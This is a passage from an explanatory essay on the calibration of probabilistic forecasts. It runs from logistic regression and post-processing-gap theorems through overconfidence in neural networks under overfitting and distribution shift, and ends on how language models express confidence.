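| The same, after the best post-processing | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

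Compared with predicting 50% for everyone, the slope of 1.45 increases the overall log loss by about 0.04 through its predictions for patients in the middle and reduces it by about 0.31 through its predictions for those at the two ends. A flatter line would be more accurate in the middle but would lose more at the ends than it gained there. A slope of 1, for example, raises the overall log loss to 0.439.

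The last row replaces each forecast with the true frequency among the patients who receive it: 0% for forecasts below 19%, 50% for those between 19% and 81%, and 100% for those above 81%. This removes the whole calibration term without using any information about a patient beyond the original forecast. But the corrected logit is no longer a straight line in $x$, so no logistic regression on $x$ can produce these probabilities.

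The same trade-off occurs with the Brier score. The current edition of scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* warns that a model with a lower Brier score can be worse calibrated if it is much better at separating the cases. It also makes a weaker claim about logistic regression than earlier editions did, saying only that it is "more likely" to be well calibrated. Its plot of a well-calibrated logistic regression uses data generated by a linear mechanism, so the model family contains the true probabilities and the short argument for calibration applies.

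### What logistic regression does guarantee

Maximum likelihood still gives logistic regression some useful properties. For one case with logit $t$, the log loss is $\ln(1+e^t) - yt$, and its slope with respect to $t$ is the forecast minus the outcome, $p - y$. The logit is a weighted sum of the features, and at the best weights the total slope with respect to each weight is zero. For every feature $j$, this gives

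$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_{ij} = 0 .$$

The intercept is the weight on a feature that equals 1 in every case, so its equation requires the forecasts to add up to the number of events. The average forecast then equals the base rate. Actuaries call this the *balance property*. It matters to them because it makes the prices in a fitted model add up to the losses the insurer paid. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, traces the general result to Nelder and Wedderburn and points out that it holds however the data arose, so even a badly wrong model can have the right average.

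The balance property depends on using the logit. A *probit* model uses the normal distribution to turn the weighted sum into a probability. Its likelihood equations give each error $y_i - p_i$ a weight that varies with the forecast, so the unweighted errors generally don't add up to zero.

If a feature is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, its equation makes the average forecast for the group match the frequency of the outcome in that group. A model with one indicator for women and another for men is therefore right on average for each sex, as Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) explain in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries. They add that the equations hold exactly only on the data used for fitting, and only for features in the model. Calibration instead requires the forecast to match the frequency of the outcome among cases that receive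 the same forecast.

The equations also have a less obvious consequence. Since the logit is a weighted sum of the features, adding the equations together with the same weights gives

$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,\text{logit}(p_i) = 0 .$$

The left-hand side is the numerator of the slope test from the previous section. A logistic regression without a penalty therefore always passes that test on its own training data, with $a=0$ and $b=1$ in Le's equation. The clinic's model passes it even with unlimited patients, because its curve is too flat in the middle and too steep near 19% and 81%, and the two errors cancel. (The 200-forecast record has a numerator of −16.6, so it can't be the output of such a model on its own training data.)

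Fissler and colleagues mention a more realistic way to get a poor fit, which is that the risk of a car accident is high for young drivers, falls with experience and rises again in old age. Suppose there are three equally large groups of drivers, with age coded as −1, 0 and 1. The risks below are made up, and the forecasts come from the best logistic regression on age:

| Drivers | Age code | True risk | Forecast | Truth minus forecast |
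|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | −1 | 30% | 26% | +4 points |
| Middle-aged | 0 | 5% | 13% | −8 points |
| Old | 1 | 10% | 6% | +4 points |

The errors add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by the age code, so both likelihood equations hold. But drivers with a forecast of 6% have twice as many accidents as those with a forecast of 13%. An insurer that used these forecasts would collect the right total while overcharging the middle-aged and undercharging everyone else.

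Giving each age group its own indicator would solve the problem, because the likelihood equations would then force all three forecasts to equal the true risks. Correcting the forecasts afterwards with a non-decreasing curve is less effective. Isotonic regression, which fits such a curve, would merge the two older groups and give both 7.5%, with 30% for the young. These forecasts are calibrated, but they are too low for old drivers and too high for middle-aged ones, so they violate the likelihood equation for age.

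The conflict is general. A model is *multiaccurate* if its errors are uncorrelated with every feature on a list. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best logistic regression is approximately multiaccurate even when training penalizes the absolute size of the weights, though a stronger penalty allows larger correlations. It also proves that, for some data, no model that passes a weighted sum of the features through a single rising curve is both multiaccurate and calibrated. In the drivers example, the only calibrated forecasts that never change direction with age are 30%, 7.5% and 7.5%; 17.5%, 17.5% and 10%; and 15% for everyone, and all three violate the equation for age.

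Maximum likelihood guarantees even less when the likelihood includes the features as well as the outcome. *Naive Bayes* models how common each feature is among events and non-events, then multiplies the evidence from all the features as if they were independent. If two features are copies of each other, it counts the same evidence twice, and a larger sample does not correct this. In scikit-learn's demonstration, which has two redundant features, naive Bayes pushes many forecasts toward 0% and 100%. Logistic regression avoids this error because it fits the weights together and can split the evidence between the copies.

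### When post-processing can't lower the loss

The clinic's model is miscalibrated, and applying a simple function to its forecasts would lower its log loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, in general, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to her forecasts lowers her expected score. This holds for any score whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability.

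The proof is by grouping the cases with the same forecast $v$. If the forecaster is calibrated, the event happens in a share $v$ of these cases, so replacing $v$ with another number can't improve the proper score. If not, the share differs from $v$ for some forecasts, and replacing those forecasts with the actual shares improves the score.

The model can therefore be far from the truth and still be calibrated, as long as changes of this one kind don't help. Decision trees can meet this condition. A tree sorts cases by a series of questions and gives one probability to all the cases in the same "leaf". Post-processing a tree's probabilities only changes the numbers on its leaves, so if training already chooses the best numbers, no post-processing can improve on them. With unlimited data, the tree is then calibrated even if its questions are poor.

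A neural network cannot change its output so freely, because an arbitrary function may jump at any number of points. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only smooth corrections, which replace a forecast $v$ by $v + \eta(v)$, where $\eta$ changes no faster than $v$ does and the result stays between 0 and 1. The *post-processing gap* is the largest reduction in the expected Brier score that such a correction can achieve:

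$$\text{pGap}(f) = E\big[(y-f)^2\big] - \min_{\eta} E\big[(y-f-\eta(f))^2\big].$$

Their main theorem ties this gap to the smooth calibration error:

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}(f).$$

The proof starts by expanding the square, which shows that a correction $\eta$ lowers the Brier score by

$$2\,E\big[(y-f)\,\eta(f)\big] - E\big[\eta(f)^2\big].$$

For the upper bound, the first expectation is at most the smooth calibration error by definition, and the second can't be negative, so no correction can gain more than $2\,\text{smCE}$.

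For the lower bound, take the weight function $\eta$ that attains the smooth calibration error, and call the error $\beta$. Using $\eta$ itself as the correction could overshoot, so use the smaller correction $\beta\eta$. Its gain is

$$2\beta^2 - \beta^2 E\big[\eta(f)^2\big] \;\ge\; \beta^2,$$

because $\eta$ is never larger than 1 in size. If a corrected forecast falls below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearest end of the scale only brings it closer to the outcome.

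If the best smooth correction lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Conversely, if the error is 0.01, the best smooth correction lowers the score by between 0.0001 and 0.02. This range is wide, but neither constant in the theorem can be improved. Someone who gives a 51% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin has an error of 0.01, and the best correction lowers their score by exactly 0.0001. The forecaster who says 49.9% on dry days and 50.1% on wet ones has an error of about 0.0005, and the best correction lowers their score by about 0.001, almost twice the error.

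The 200-forecast record lies between these extremes if we treat its observed frequencies as the true ones. Its smooth calibration error is 0.016, so by the theorem, the gap is between about 0.0003 and 0.032. Replacing each forecast with its observed frequency is a smooth correction here, because the changes to forecasts 20 points apart differ by at most 5 points. The gap is therefore 0.0028, the reliability term from Murphy's decomposition.

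A small smooth calibration error does not guarantee that a plot of the forecasts will look good. The clinic's model has forecasts that are wrong by 12 points on average, but its smooth calibration error is only about 0.012. Forecasts just below 81% are 31 points too high, and those just above 81% are 19 points too low. A weight function that changes slowly must give these neighboring forecasts nearly equal weight, so their errors largely cancel. Smooth corrections lower the Brier score by about 0.013, compared with 0.022 for a correction that is allowed to jump.

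*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that the smooth calibration error closely tracks how much people could gain from smooth corrections to the forecasts, provided that their losses also change smoothly with the forecast. Without that condition, estimating the gain from data is intractable. A doctor who operates on every patient whose forecast is above 80% has a loss that jumps at 80%, so a small smooth calibration error is a poor guide to how much she could lose.

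### The version for log loss

The theorem fails if log loss simply replaces the Brier score. Suppose two equally common types of case have true probabilities of 10% and 90%, and a model gives them forecasts extremely close to 0% and 100%. The smooth calibration error is about 0.05, but as the forecasts approach 0% and 100%, the log loss grows without limit, and so does the reduction from correcting the forecasts.

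Błasiok and colleagues solve this by correcting the logit instead of the probability. A correction may move the logit by up to 4, and the size of the move may change no faster than the logit itself. They define a matching calibration error, $\text{smCE}^*$, whose weights depend on the logit and change at most a quarter as fast as it does. (The quarter comes from the fact that a probability never changes more than a quarter as fast as its logit.) With $\text{pGap}^*$ for the largest reduction in expected log loss, the result is

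$$2\,(\text{smCE}^*)^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap}^* \;\le\; 4\,\text{smCE}^*, \qquad \text{smCE} \le \text{smCE}^* .$$

If no smooth correction of the logit can lower the log loss by more than 0.0002, the ordinary smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. For the clinic's model, $\text{smCE}^*$ is about 0.018, so smooth corrections can lower the log loss by at most about 0.07, slightly less than the 0.078 achieved by the unrestricted correction.

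Working with logits also suits how engineers build neural networks. A network for yes/no outcomes normally computes a logit and converts it to a probability in its last step, and engineers add any extra layers before that conversion.

### Penalized training and depth

To use the theorem, one needs a reason to expect that training leaves no large gain for post-processing. Błasiok and colleagues prove that one kind of training does this. It minimizes the expected Brier score plus a penalty,

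$$E\big[(y-f(x))^2\big] + \lambda\,\mu(f),$$

where $\mu(f)$ measures the model's complexity, for example by its number of layers. The proof needs two conditions. The family must contain every smooth correction of each of its members, and a correction must not raise the complexity by more than 1.

No correction can lower the chosen model's Brier score by more than $\lambda$. If one did, the corrected model would also be in the family and its penalty would be at most $\lambda$ higher, so its total would be lower than the chosen model's, which is already the lowest. The post-processing gap is therefore at most $\lambda$, and the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. If each extra layer must lower the Brier score by at least 0.0001 to offset its penalty, the error is at most 0.01.

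A second procedure replaces the penalty with a stopping rule. It finds the best model of a given size, then the best model that is larger by just enough to include any smooth correction. If the larger model improves the expected loss by less than $\alpha$, the procedure stops and keeps the smaller one, whose smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$. Otherwise it continues from the larger size. Each step lowers the loss by at least $\alpha$, and the loss starts at no more than 1, so there are at most $1/\alpha$ steps.

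Both proofs assume that training finds the best model of its kind and measures the loss over the whole population. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, extend the penalty result to finite samples, using the common penalty on the squared size of a model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error on new cases satisfies

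$$\text{smCE} \;\le\; \sqrt{\lambda + \text{err}} \;+\; 6R \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where err is the amount by which training missed the best penalized loss, $n$ is the number of training cases, and $R$ measures how well the family can fit random noise.

This result also requires the family to contain the smooth corrections of its members. Fujisawa and Futami show that this condition is restrictive for *kernel* methods, which base each forecast on the training cases most similar to the new one. The condition holds for a similarity measure called the Laplace kernel when there is one input, but they prove that it fails for the same kernel with several inputs and for the popular Gaussian kernel. They can still bound the error in those cases, but the bound shrinks more slowly as the data grow.

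Even in the favorable case, the term for $R$ in the bound is at least $12/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.12 with 10,000 cases and 0.012 with a million. The actual error may be much smaller, and the paper's experiments did produce well-calibrated models, but for most data sets the theorem alone isn't enough to show that the error is small.

Logistic regression fails the condition because its family doesn't include models that apply a nonlinear function to the logit. It does include every model obtained by multiplying the logit by a constant or adding a constant to it, which is why training always leaves $b=1$ and $a=0$. But calibrating the predictions for the clinic's patients requires a function of the logit that is flat between −1 and 1 and steep outside that range.

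A network with one hidden layer can do this with two units. Each unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. The network's logit is then

$$c\,\big[\max(0,\,x-1) - \max(0,\,-x-1)\big].$$

Between −1 and 1, both units output zero and the forecast is exactly 50%. Outside that range, the logit moves away from zero at a rate set by $c$. At $c = 10$ the log loss is about 0.367, well below logistic regression's 0.424, and it approaches the minimum of 0.347 as $c$ grows.

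Depth helps in general because an extra layer or two can compute a smooth function of the earlier layers' output, so training can use spare layers to correct miscalibration. This suggests that an engineer who wants calibrated forecasts should choose a model family that also contains the recalibrated versions of its models, even if it is far from containing the true distribution.

### Does ordinary training meet the condition?

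Nobody has proved that the usual training of deep networks ends with a small post-processing gap. The usual method, *stochastic gradient descent*, repeatedly takes a few cases and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on those cases. It does not explicitly search for the best model of a given complexity, which the proofs require.

Błasiok and colleagues give three informal reasons to expect a small gap anyway. First, if adding a layer to a leading model would noticeably lower its loss on new cases, its developers would probably have added it. Second, gradient descent may favor simple networks, as many theorists suspect, in which case it could act like training with a suitable penalty. Third, gradient descent may easily be able to change a deep network so that it corrects its own output, in which case it would have done so before training ended.

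These reasons are plausible, but the explanation depends almost entirely on them. The theorem works in both directions, so assuming that training leaves no smooth gain is nearly the same as assuming that the model is calibrated. The theorem does provide a weaker-looking condition to argue for, since it is easier to believe that a network has no simple improvement left than that it has found the true probabilities.

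Gradient descent stops when small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss, but correcting the model's predicted probabilities may still lower it. Even though no other weights would give the clinic's logistic regression a lower log loss, such a correction lowers it by 18%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the equivalence between calibration and the absence of useful corrections to outcomes with many classes, but it also treats the claim about training as an assumption with only partial theoretical support. Part of that support is a result that if small networks can compute a set of corrections, those corrections can improve the best network in a slightly larger family only a little. This still assumes that training finds the best network. Błasiok and colleagues add that a full proof would first have to define precisely which networks, training settings and kinds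 of data it covers.

The condition can be checked for any particular model by fitting a smooth correction on one set of new cases and measuring the improvement on another. According to Błasiok and colleagues, the small networks of the early 2000s were well calibrated, the much larger image classifiers of around 2017 were not, and many later networks are well calibrated again. Depth alone can't explain this pattern, because the 2017 classifiers had plenty of layers to represent such a correction.

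Błasiok and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The theorem concerns the loss on new cases, while training lowers the loss on the training cases. With enough varied data, the two losses are almost the same. The earlier image classifiers fitted small data sets perfectly, so correcting their probabilities could greatly reduce the loss on new images even if it could not reduce the loss on the training images.

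## Why does fitting a finite data set tend to make models overconfident?

Maximum likelihood training raises the probability a model gives to the training outcomes, but calibration is judged on new cases. A flexible enough model can fit the training outcomes closely, including the part that was due to chance, which makes its probabilities too extreme for new cases. This happens even when the model family contains the true probabilities, so it is a separate problem from the poor fit of the logistic regression in the previous section.

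### Two patients and a line

Suppose a clinic has data on only two patients, a healthy one with a measurement of $x=-1$ and an ill one with $x=1$. It fits the model $\text{logit}\,f(x) = wx$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of illness. The log loss on each patient is $\ln(1+e^{-w})$, which falls whenever $w$ rises, so no finite weight maximizes the likelihood. As $w$ grows, the forecast for patients with $x=1$ climbs toward 100%.

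Now suppose that in the whole population, 70% of patients with $x=1$ and 30% of those with $x=-1$ are ill. The right weight is then $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

| Weight $w$ | Forecast at $x=1$ | Log loss on the two patients | Expected log loss on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.356 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.507 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 3.000 |

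Both losses fall until the weight reaches 0.85. Beyond that, the loss on new patients rises while the loss on the two known patients keeps falling, so the clinic can't tell from the training data when to stop. The clinic wasn't unlucky, since 49% of such pairs would have the same two outcomes.

The same thing happens whenever the data are *separable*, meaning that a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two features) has all the events on one side and all the non-events on the other. Increasing the weights in the direction that separates the data lowers the loss on every training case at once. The total loss is therefore never flat at any finite weights, and gradient descent has nowhere to stop. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow. After $t$ steps they are

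$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + r(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is a fixed set of weights and the remainder $r(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets. For the training cases closest to the dividing line, the logit grows by about 2.3 each time the number of steps increases tenfold. That cuts the stated chance of being wrong to about a tenth, although the model has seen no new evidence.

The direction $\hat w$ is a good one. It gives the dividing line with the widest gap to the nearest cases on either side, and this often classifies new cases well. Longer training can therefore improve a model's answers while ruining its probabilities. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a neural network that they trained without any penalty on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes:

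| Passes through the training data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Training log loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Error on held-out images | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Log loss on held-out images | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The network got 8.9% of the images wrong. If nearly all of its final log loss of 1.18 came from those images, their average loss was about 13, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about two in a million. Soudry and colleagues advise engineers to watch the error rate instead of the log loss, because the rise in log loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse". This is sound advice for someone who needs only the predicted classes, but the model is getting much worse for anyone who uses its probabilities.

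Data are often separable when there are many features. If there are at least as many features as cases, and no feature is redundant, the data are always separable. According to *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018), even features unrelated to the outcome will almost certainly separate a large data set if they number more than half the cases. For example, a logistic regression fitted to 600 irrelevant measurements from each of 1,000 patients could predict every diagnosis in the records with complete certainty. Fewer features are enough if they carry information about the outcome.

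### Overconfidence with the right model and plenty of data

Maximum likelihood also produces overconfidence when the data are not separable. Textbooks suggest that five or ten cases per feature are enough for the fitted coefficients to be about right on average. Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 cases with 800 independent features, or five cases per feature, and drew the outcomes from a logistic model. The fitted coefficients were on average about 1.5 times their true values. With ten cases per feature, they were still 1.17 times their true values.

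With 800 coefficients to adjust, the fit can explain some outcomes that were really due to chance. This makes events and non-events look easier to separate than they are, and the likelihood then favors larger weights, as it did for the two patients. The coefficients also pick up random errors. These errors help on the training cases but only add noise to the logit of a new one. In the simulation with five cases per feature, the fitted logit of a new case is about 1.5 times the true logit, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 2.1. (The true logits themselves have a standard deviation of only 2.2.)

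Noise in the estimated coefficients would cause overconfidence even if the estimates were right on average. A case with a very high fitted logit probably has a fairly high true logit plus noise that raised the estimate, so the fitted value overstates the evidence. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, derived the resulting calibration curve for normally distributed features. Among new cases with a fitted logit of $L$, the event happens with probability

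$$E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(bL+sZ)}}\right],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The true logits of these cases are centered on $bL$ and have a standard deviation of $s$. Sur and Candès's results imply that $b$ is about 0.48 and $s$ about 1.20 with five cases per feature, and about 0.74 and 0.84 with ten.

Take a forecast of 90%, which is a logit of 2.20. With five cases per feature, the true logits average only 1.05, which corresponds to 74%. Their spread lowers the frequency further, to 69%, because above 50% the probability curve flattens, so a logit that is too low costs more than an equally large error upward gains. The formula gives these frequencies for other forecasts:

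| Forecast | Frequency with ten cases per feature | Frequency with five cases per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 58% |
| 90% | 81% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% |

With ten cases per feature, the model is slightly more overconfident than the forecaster in the 200-forecast record. It still passes the slope test on its own training cases, so the overconfidence can show up only on new cases.

Bai and colleagues proved that this kind of logistic regression is overconfident at every forecast above 50% (and, by symmetry, below it) when the numbers of features and cases are both large and the ratio of features to cases is small. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to that ratio, so doubling the number of cases about halves it but does not turn it into underconfidence. In older theory, which keeps the number of features fixed while the data grow without limit, overconfidence and underconfidence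 are about equally likely.

Bai and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 cases. The model was overconfident every time, and the predicted curves almost matched the simulated ones. They also fitted a logistic regression to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, using the 3,072 pixel values as features, and it was overconfident about the real labels. To rule out a poor fit as the cause, they replaced the labels with random ones drawn from the fitted model, so that the model family was exactly right, and refitted it. The overconfidence got worse.

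About half of the outcomes in Sur and Candès's simulations are events, so the ten cases per feature in the table amount to five events per feature. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have ten. Following that rule would leave a gap of 4 or 5 percentage points at a forecast of 90%, given the proportionality that Bai and colleagues found. That error is tolerable for many purposes, but a model with a few hundred features would need several thousand patients to achieve it.

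Overconfidence is not mathematically inevitable. Bai and colleagues constructed an unusual replacement for the logistic curve that makes the fitted model underconfident, but only for forecasts between 50% and 51%.

### The image classifiers of 2017

Neural networks have far more adjustable weights than these regressions, often more than they have training cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to the consequences. It compared LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, with the much deeper image classifiers of its time. The ECEs it reported, computed with 15 bins, included the following (CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes).

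| Network | Layers | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5 | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 40 | 0.033 | 0.104 |
| Wide ResNet | 32 | 0.045 | 0.150 |
| ResNet | 110 | 0.046 | 0.165 |

On CIFAR-100, the Wide ResNet had an average confidence of 87% and was right 72% of the time. This 15-point difference equals its ECE, so almost all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

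The gap between old and new networks is much smaller on CIFAR-10. One reason is that average confidence can't exceed 100%, so it can't exceed accuracy by more than the error rate. Networks make far fewer errors with ten classes than with 100. The same limit explains why Guo and colleagues found ECEs below 0.01 on two data sets where the networks were wrong only 2% to 3% of the time. A low ECE on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a training method produces good probabilities.

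Guo and colleagues looked for causes by varying one property of a CIFAR-100 network at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or wider made it more accurate but greatly increased its ECE. *Batch normalization*, which rescales the signals inside a network during training and makes very deep networks easier to train, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Strengthening *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, kept improving calibration well past the point at which accuracy was best.

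The results for depth, width and weight decay fit the example of the two patients, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. A larger network can separate its training images more easily, and once it has, only larger logits can lower the training loss. Weight decay limits the size of the weights. The result for batch normalization is harder to explain this way, and Guo and colleagues leave the question open.

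They also tracked the error and the log loss on test images during training. Both fell sharply at the 250th pass through the data, when they cut the size of the training steps to a tenth. After that the log loss rose again, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. An engineer who kept the version with the fewest errors would have kept one of the more overconfident ones. Researchers in the late 2010s competed on accuracy, so this choice was probably common.

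### Were small networks calibrated, and are newer ones?

Guo and colleagues contrasted their results with *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which found that neural networks predict well-calibrated probabilities. A conference abstract with the same title (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2005) describes tests of 2,000 models on each of seven problems, using seven kinds of learning algorithm. Neural networks and averaged ("bagged") decision trees were the best calibrated.

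But the tasks in 2005 had only two possible answers, while CIFAR-100 has a hundred. Even LeNet was not well calibrated on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 0.049. Comparing the two periods therefore mixes network size with task difficulty, and Guo and colleagues' experiments on depth and width are better evidence that size affects calibration.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and Lucas, 2022) offers a simple way to combine these findings, by splitting a network's calibration error on new cases into its calibration error on the training cases and the difference between the two. In the paper's experiments, the networks were typically calibrated on their training cases, and the difference in calibration error was no larger than the ordinary *generalization gap*, the difference between the error rates on new cases and on training cases.

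A network that classifies every training image correctly with near certainty is calibrated on those images. If it is just as certain about new images but gets 27% of them wrong, it is overconfident by 27 points, the most that Carrell and colleagues' limit allows. The network that Guo and colleagues followed during training ended near that error rate with an ECE of 0.127, so its confidence dropped on new images, but not nearly enough to match its accuracy. By the same limit, a network that does about equally well on old and new cases should be nearly calibrated, however large it is. The limit is a pattern seen in experiments, not a theorem, and a large generalization gap does not guarantee overconfidence.

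Later image classifiers broke the trend toward worse calibration. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet. Several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had studied. The best were the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. Within most families, the larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated than the smaller ones.

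The models in that comparison are more than five years old, but the problem persists. Calibration and accuracy still compete enough that *Calibration in One Go* (2026) proposes learning them jointly.

### Does more data explain the improvement?

Błasiok and colleagues suggest that newer networks are better calibrated because they are trained on massive data sets. The logistic regressions support this, since their overconfidence shrinks in proportion as the number of cases grows. However, the most direct evidence on image classifiers, from Minderer and colleagues, goes against it.

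They studied a family called BiT, whose models first learn from one large collection of images (*pretraining*) and then train further on ImageNet. Three versions of each model differed in the size of the first collection. The ECEs below are from after a simple correction for average over- or underconfidence:

| Images in pretraining | Smaller BiT model | Larger BiT model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
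| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

More pretraining data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration. The versions in the table also differed in how long they trained, so Minderer and colleagues ran further experiments that varied the amount of data and the length of training separately. The amount of data still had no significant effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but worse calibrated, much as in the 2017 experiments. Minderer and colleagues speculate that network design matters most, because the two best families don't use convolutions.

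This is good evidence that pretraining on a large collection of images is not enough to produce calibration. It is a weaker test of what Błasiok and colleagues proposed, because every BiT model finished its training on the same ImageNet images and could become overconfident on them, however many other images it had trained on. The correction also weakens the test because it removes average overconfidence, the error that fitting a finite data set tends to produce.

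The measurements are also too noisy to detect small effects. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with about 400 images in each, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.01 by chance. Among the corrected BiT models, the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

A cleaner test would use a model that is trained on each case only once. If the loss on each case is measured just before the model trains on it, the training loss is a loss on new data, so any overfitting would show up in it. Błasiok and colleagues point out that many language models are trained this way. This removes only one source of miscalibration, however. The logistic regression from the previous section remained miscalibrated even with unlimited patients.

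### When the population changes

A large training set also does not prevent miscalibration if the new cases come from a different population. Calibration is an average over a particular mix of cases, and the mix can change even when nothing else does. The forecaster in the first section gave a 40% chance of rain on two equally common types of day, one with a 10% chance and the other with a 70% chance. If the drier type becomes three times as common as the other, it will rain on only 25% of the days when she forecasts 40%.

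With images, the change usually makes the task harder, and a network's confidence tends to fall by less than its accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on distorted ones. They used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the median ECE over these 80 conditions and the level that the worst quarter exceeded:

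| | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: worst quarter above | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Averaging the forecasts of ten networks, each trained from a different random starting point, helped a great deal. The networks' forecasts are similar on familiar images but often differ on distorted ones, and averaging conflicting forecasts gives a less confident one. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Making one network twice as wide did not help with the stronger distortions, so the benefit did not come from having more weights.

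Ovadia and colleagues also trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements, using a single pass through 37 million examples, which should leave little room for overfitting. They then randomly replaced some of the category labels to imitate how categories in such data appear and disappear over time. The median ECE over the altered versions of the data was 0.097. A correction fitted on unaltered data worsened it slightly, to 0.113.

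The change is most extreme when none of the answers available to the model is right. Ovadia and colleagues gave images of letters to networks trained only to recognize handwritten digits, and most of the methods they tested still produced very confident predictions. The training loss does not penalize this confidence, because it depends only on predictions for the training images, all of which were digits.

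Minderer and colleagues found that as image distortions grew stronger, calibration declined more slowly in two newer designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, than in other families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but held up better under distortion. The families that were best calibrated on ordinary images generally remained so on several other collections, including drawings and sculptures of the same objects.

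Ovadia and colleagues had concluded that good calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to changed data. The two results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of training or correcting the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different designs. Good calibration on ordinary images is thus some reason to choose one design over another, but it does not justify trusting the chosen model's probabilities in a new setting, since calibration generally worsened as the distortions became more severe, even in the best families.

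## Why are base language models often calibrated, and what does later training do to them?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers minimize the log loss of these probabilities on a huge collection of text, so pretraining is a form of maximum likelihood. The result is a *base model*. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve problems that a program can check. This produces a *post-trained model*, like those behind chat products.

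Base models are often well calibrated when they answer questions, while post-trained models tend to be overconfident. But the size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on how confidence is measured.

### Three kinds of confidence

A language model's simplest forecast is the probability it assigns to the next token. In a multiple-choice question with lettered options, a single token is the whole answer, so the probability of "B" is a forecast that B is right. Token probabilities work badly as forecasts for longer answers, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that assigns a high probability to Paris being the answer may divide that probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Length also lowers the product, regardless of content. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 99%, the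 whole response has a probability of only about 37%.

*Agreement between samples* avoids this problem. The tester asks the same question many times, sampling each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and groups the responses by meaning. If 35 out of 50 responses mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing "I'm 80% sure". This is usually the only expression of confidence users see. But the number is generated text, and it need not match the probabilities that produced the answer.

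Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense report an extreme mismatch between a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). They showed the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a series of questions with proposed answers. When they asked whether each answer was true and used the probability of the token "true" as the model's confidence, the ECE was 0.04. When they asked for a percentage instead, it was 0.52. Conversely, in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues describe models that correctly repeat that a coin has a 70% chance of heads, but do not produce "heads" 70% of the time when asked to simulate the toss.

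### The early evidence

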